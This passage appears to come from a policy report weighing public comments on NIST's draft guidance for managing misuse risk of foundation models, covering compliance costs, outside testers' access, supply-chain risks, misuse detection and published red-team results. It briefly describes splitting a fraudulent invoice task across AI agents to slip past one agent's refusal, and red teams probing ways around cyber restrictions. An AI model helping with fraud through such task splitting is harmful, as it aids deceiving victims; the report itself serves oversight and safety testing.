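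The AI Alliance also worried about the cost of complying with inconsistent guidance from different governments. Small companies may have to meet several sets of requirements, an expense that large companies can absorb more easily. To address this, it proposed that NIST build on existing frameworks and benchmarks. This would help measurement most if several governments accepted the same test report, because rerunning a test in a slightly different format adds cost but little new information.

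The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, was more optimistic about the expense. Its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), which addressed the second draft, argued that good risk management can pay for itself by preventing lawsuits and attracting customers, staff and investors. It cited a report by the consulting firm Bain in which organisations with an effective approach to responsible AI had twice the profit impact from their AI work as those without one. That comparison does not show that the approach caused the profits, because well-run companies may do better at both. It also concerns responsible AI in general, so it is weak evidence that an uplift study would repay its cost.

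### Access for outside testers

Some commenters on the second draft were more concerned that companies would be measuring their own products than that NIST was asking too much. CDT wanted developers to consult independent experts on threat profiles and test design, include them in red teams, and let independent evaluators test each model before release. It reasoned that employees have a strong interest in the outcome of a risk assessment.

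The second draft only partly provides for independent testing before deployment. Practice 1.1 suggests that experts might experiment with partly trained versions of a model, and Practice 4.2 treats independence as one factor in choosing a red team. Practice 6.4 covers access for vetted outside researchers, including to versions with fewer safeguards, but only for research after deployment. By then, an independent tester who finds a serious problem may be too late to prevent harm, especially if the developer has published the weights.

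CDT accepted that companies have reasons for caution, since threat profiles may contain sensitive information and red teams may need details of a model's design. It proposed protecting against disclosure instead of relying only on employees. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that this is practical. But OpenAI had the power to approve METR's post, which shows that a developer can grant extensive access and still control what the public learns from it.

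The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation in Washington, asked NIST in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) to recommend that companies decide what levels of risk are unacceptable before they measure anything. This would require hardly any resources, and even a company with no outside testers could do it.

SIIA feared that public reports on misuse risks could give attackers a roadmap and expose companies to legal liability. The Center for AI Policy asked NIST to clarify which documents developers should share beyond their public reports. CDT suggested that NIST explain the purpose of each document, because internal records need a different form from those written for outsiders. These requests are compatible, since a developer could keep a detailed record for trusted evaluators and publish a shorter version.

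### Uses the developer cannot foresee

An outside tester can examine a finished model but not every product that other companies will later build on it. The AI Alliance argued that the original developer cannot anticipate all the ways a model will be used. It said that summarising a restaurant's lunch menu, for example, carries very different risks from summarising possible terrorist threats, although the model performs the same technical task. SIIA applied the point to measurement, arguing that Objective 4 depends heavily on how people use a model and who they are.

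In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), which addressed the first draft, the Center for Data Innovation recommended that NIST distinguish predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots. The center also wanted NIST to address systems of several AI agents, in which misuse of one could spread to others. Testing a single model would miss this. For instance, one agent might refuse to write a fraudulent invoice but agree to correct the spelling in an invoice that another agent had written.

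In response, NIST added a section on other companies in the supply chain to the second draft. Companies that adapt a model can start from the original developer's information and then manage the risks of their own product. The AI Alliance later claimed that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. This section and the draft's greater emphasis on marginal risk support that claim.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute directs these companies to Objectives 5 and 6 in particular, which cover safeguards and monitoring. It refers to Objective 4 only indirectly, by advising them to review all seven objectives if necessary. This is a weakness because the company that connects a model to an email system is often the only one able to test the combination before customers use it. It would be sensible for the original developer to measure the model's general abilities and how well its safeguards resist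 misuse, and for the company connecting it to email to test whether the finished product can find employees, write to them and answer their questions.

Nobody can test every use in advance, so some measurement has to continue after release. The Institute for Security and Technology proposed a new Practice 6.6, under which developers would evaluate how well they detect, respond to and reduce misuse. They would examine both the cases they caught and those they missed at first. The second draft already advises developers to assess their detection systems periodically, including through red-teaming, so the proposal mainly adds an evaluation of what happens after detection.

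Misuse that escapes detection is hard to count, but developers can estimate it. Suppose a developer secretly stages 100 fraudulent requests and its monitoring catches 70 of them. In the same month, it catches 350 real ones. If real and staged requests are equally easy to detect, the total number of real ones is about

350 ÷ 0.70 = 500

and the monitoring missed about 150. The estimate depends on how realistic the staged requests are. Experienced criminals may hide their intentions better than the developer's staff do, in which case the true number would be higher. For this reason, a red team with relevant expertise should write the requests. The method also requires the developer to see how people use its model, so it will not work for copies that users run on their own computers.

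### What developers already publish

The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests five sets of records for Practices 4.1 and 4.2. OpenAI's publications on GPT-6 Astra include material that fits at least part of each set. The last column shows what a developer that has run the tests still needs to produce each set.

| Suggested record | Example from GPT-6 Astra | What the record requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks for each threat profile, their results and a sample of the data | Results on biology tests and on a new test with 20 browser flaws | Existing test files, and a check for sensitive details |
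| A method that others could reproduce | Two scores for one biology test, with refusals counted as wrong and as right | Staff time to write up prompts, settings and grading |
| How the tests relate to misuse, and what remains uncertain | An acknowledgement that laboratory studies might change the biology conclusion | Expert judgement |
| Each red-team exercise's purpose, team, resources, access and time | The purpose of one set of tests: getting around the cyber restrictions | A log of the exercise |
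| The level of success, and the red team's own interpretation | Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Existing results, and comments from the team |

OpenAI acknowledged the uncertainty in its results. It also reported two scores for one biology test, which helps readers, but anyone repeating the test would need the prompts and settings too.

The refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing who was on the team, what access they had and how long they worked. A rate of 91.5% would be impressive against a skilled team that worked for a month, but worrying against a list of well-known tricks.

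The omissions that Reed and colleagues found in their independent review of three companies' 2025 reports are not due to gaps in scientific knowledge. For example, to state which results would change its conclusion, a company only needs to decide this before it runs the tests.
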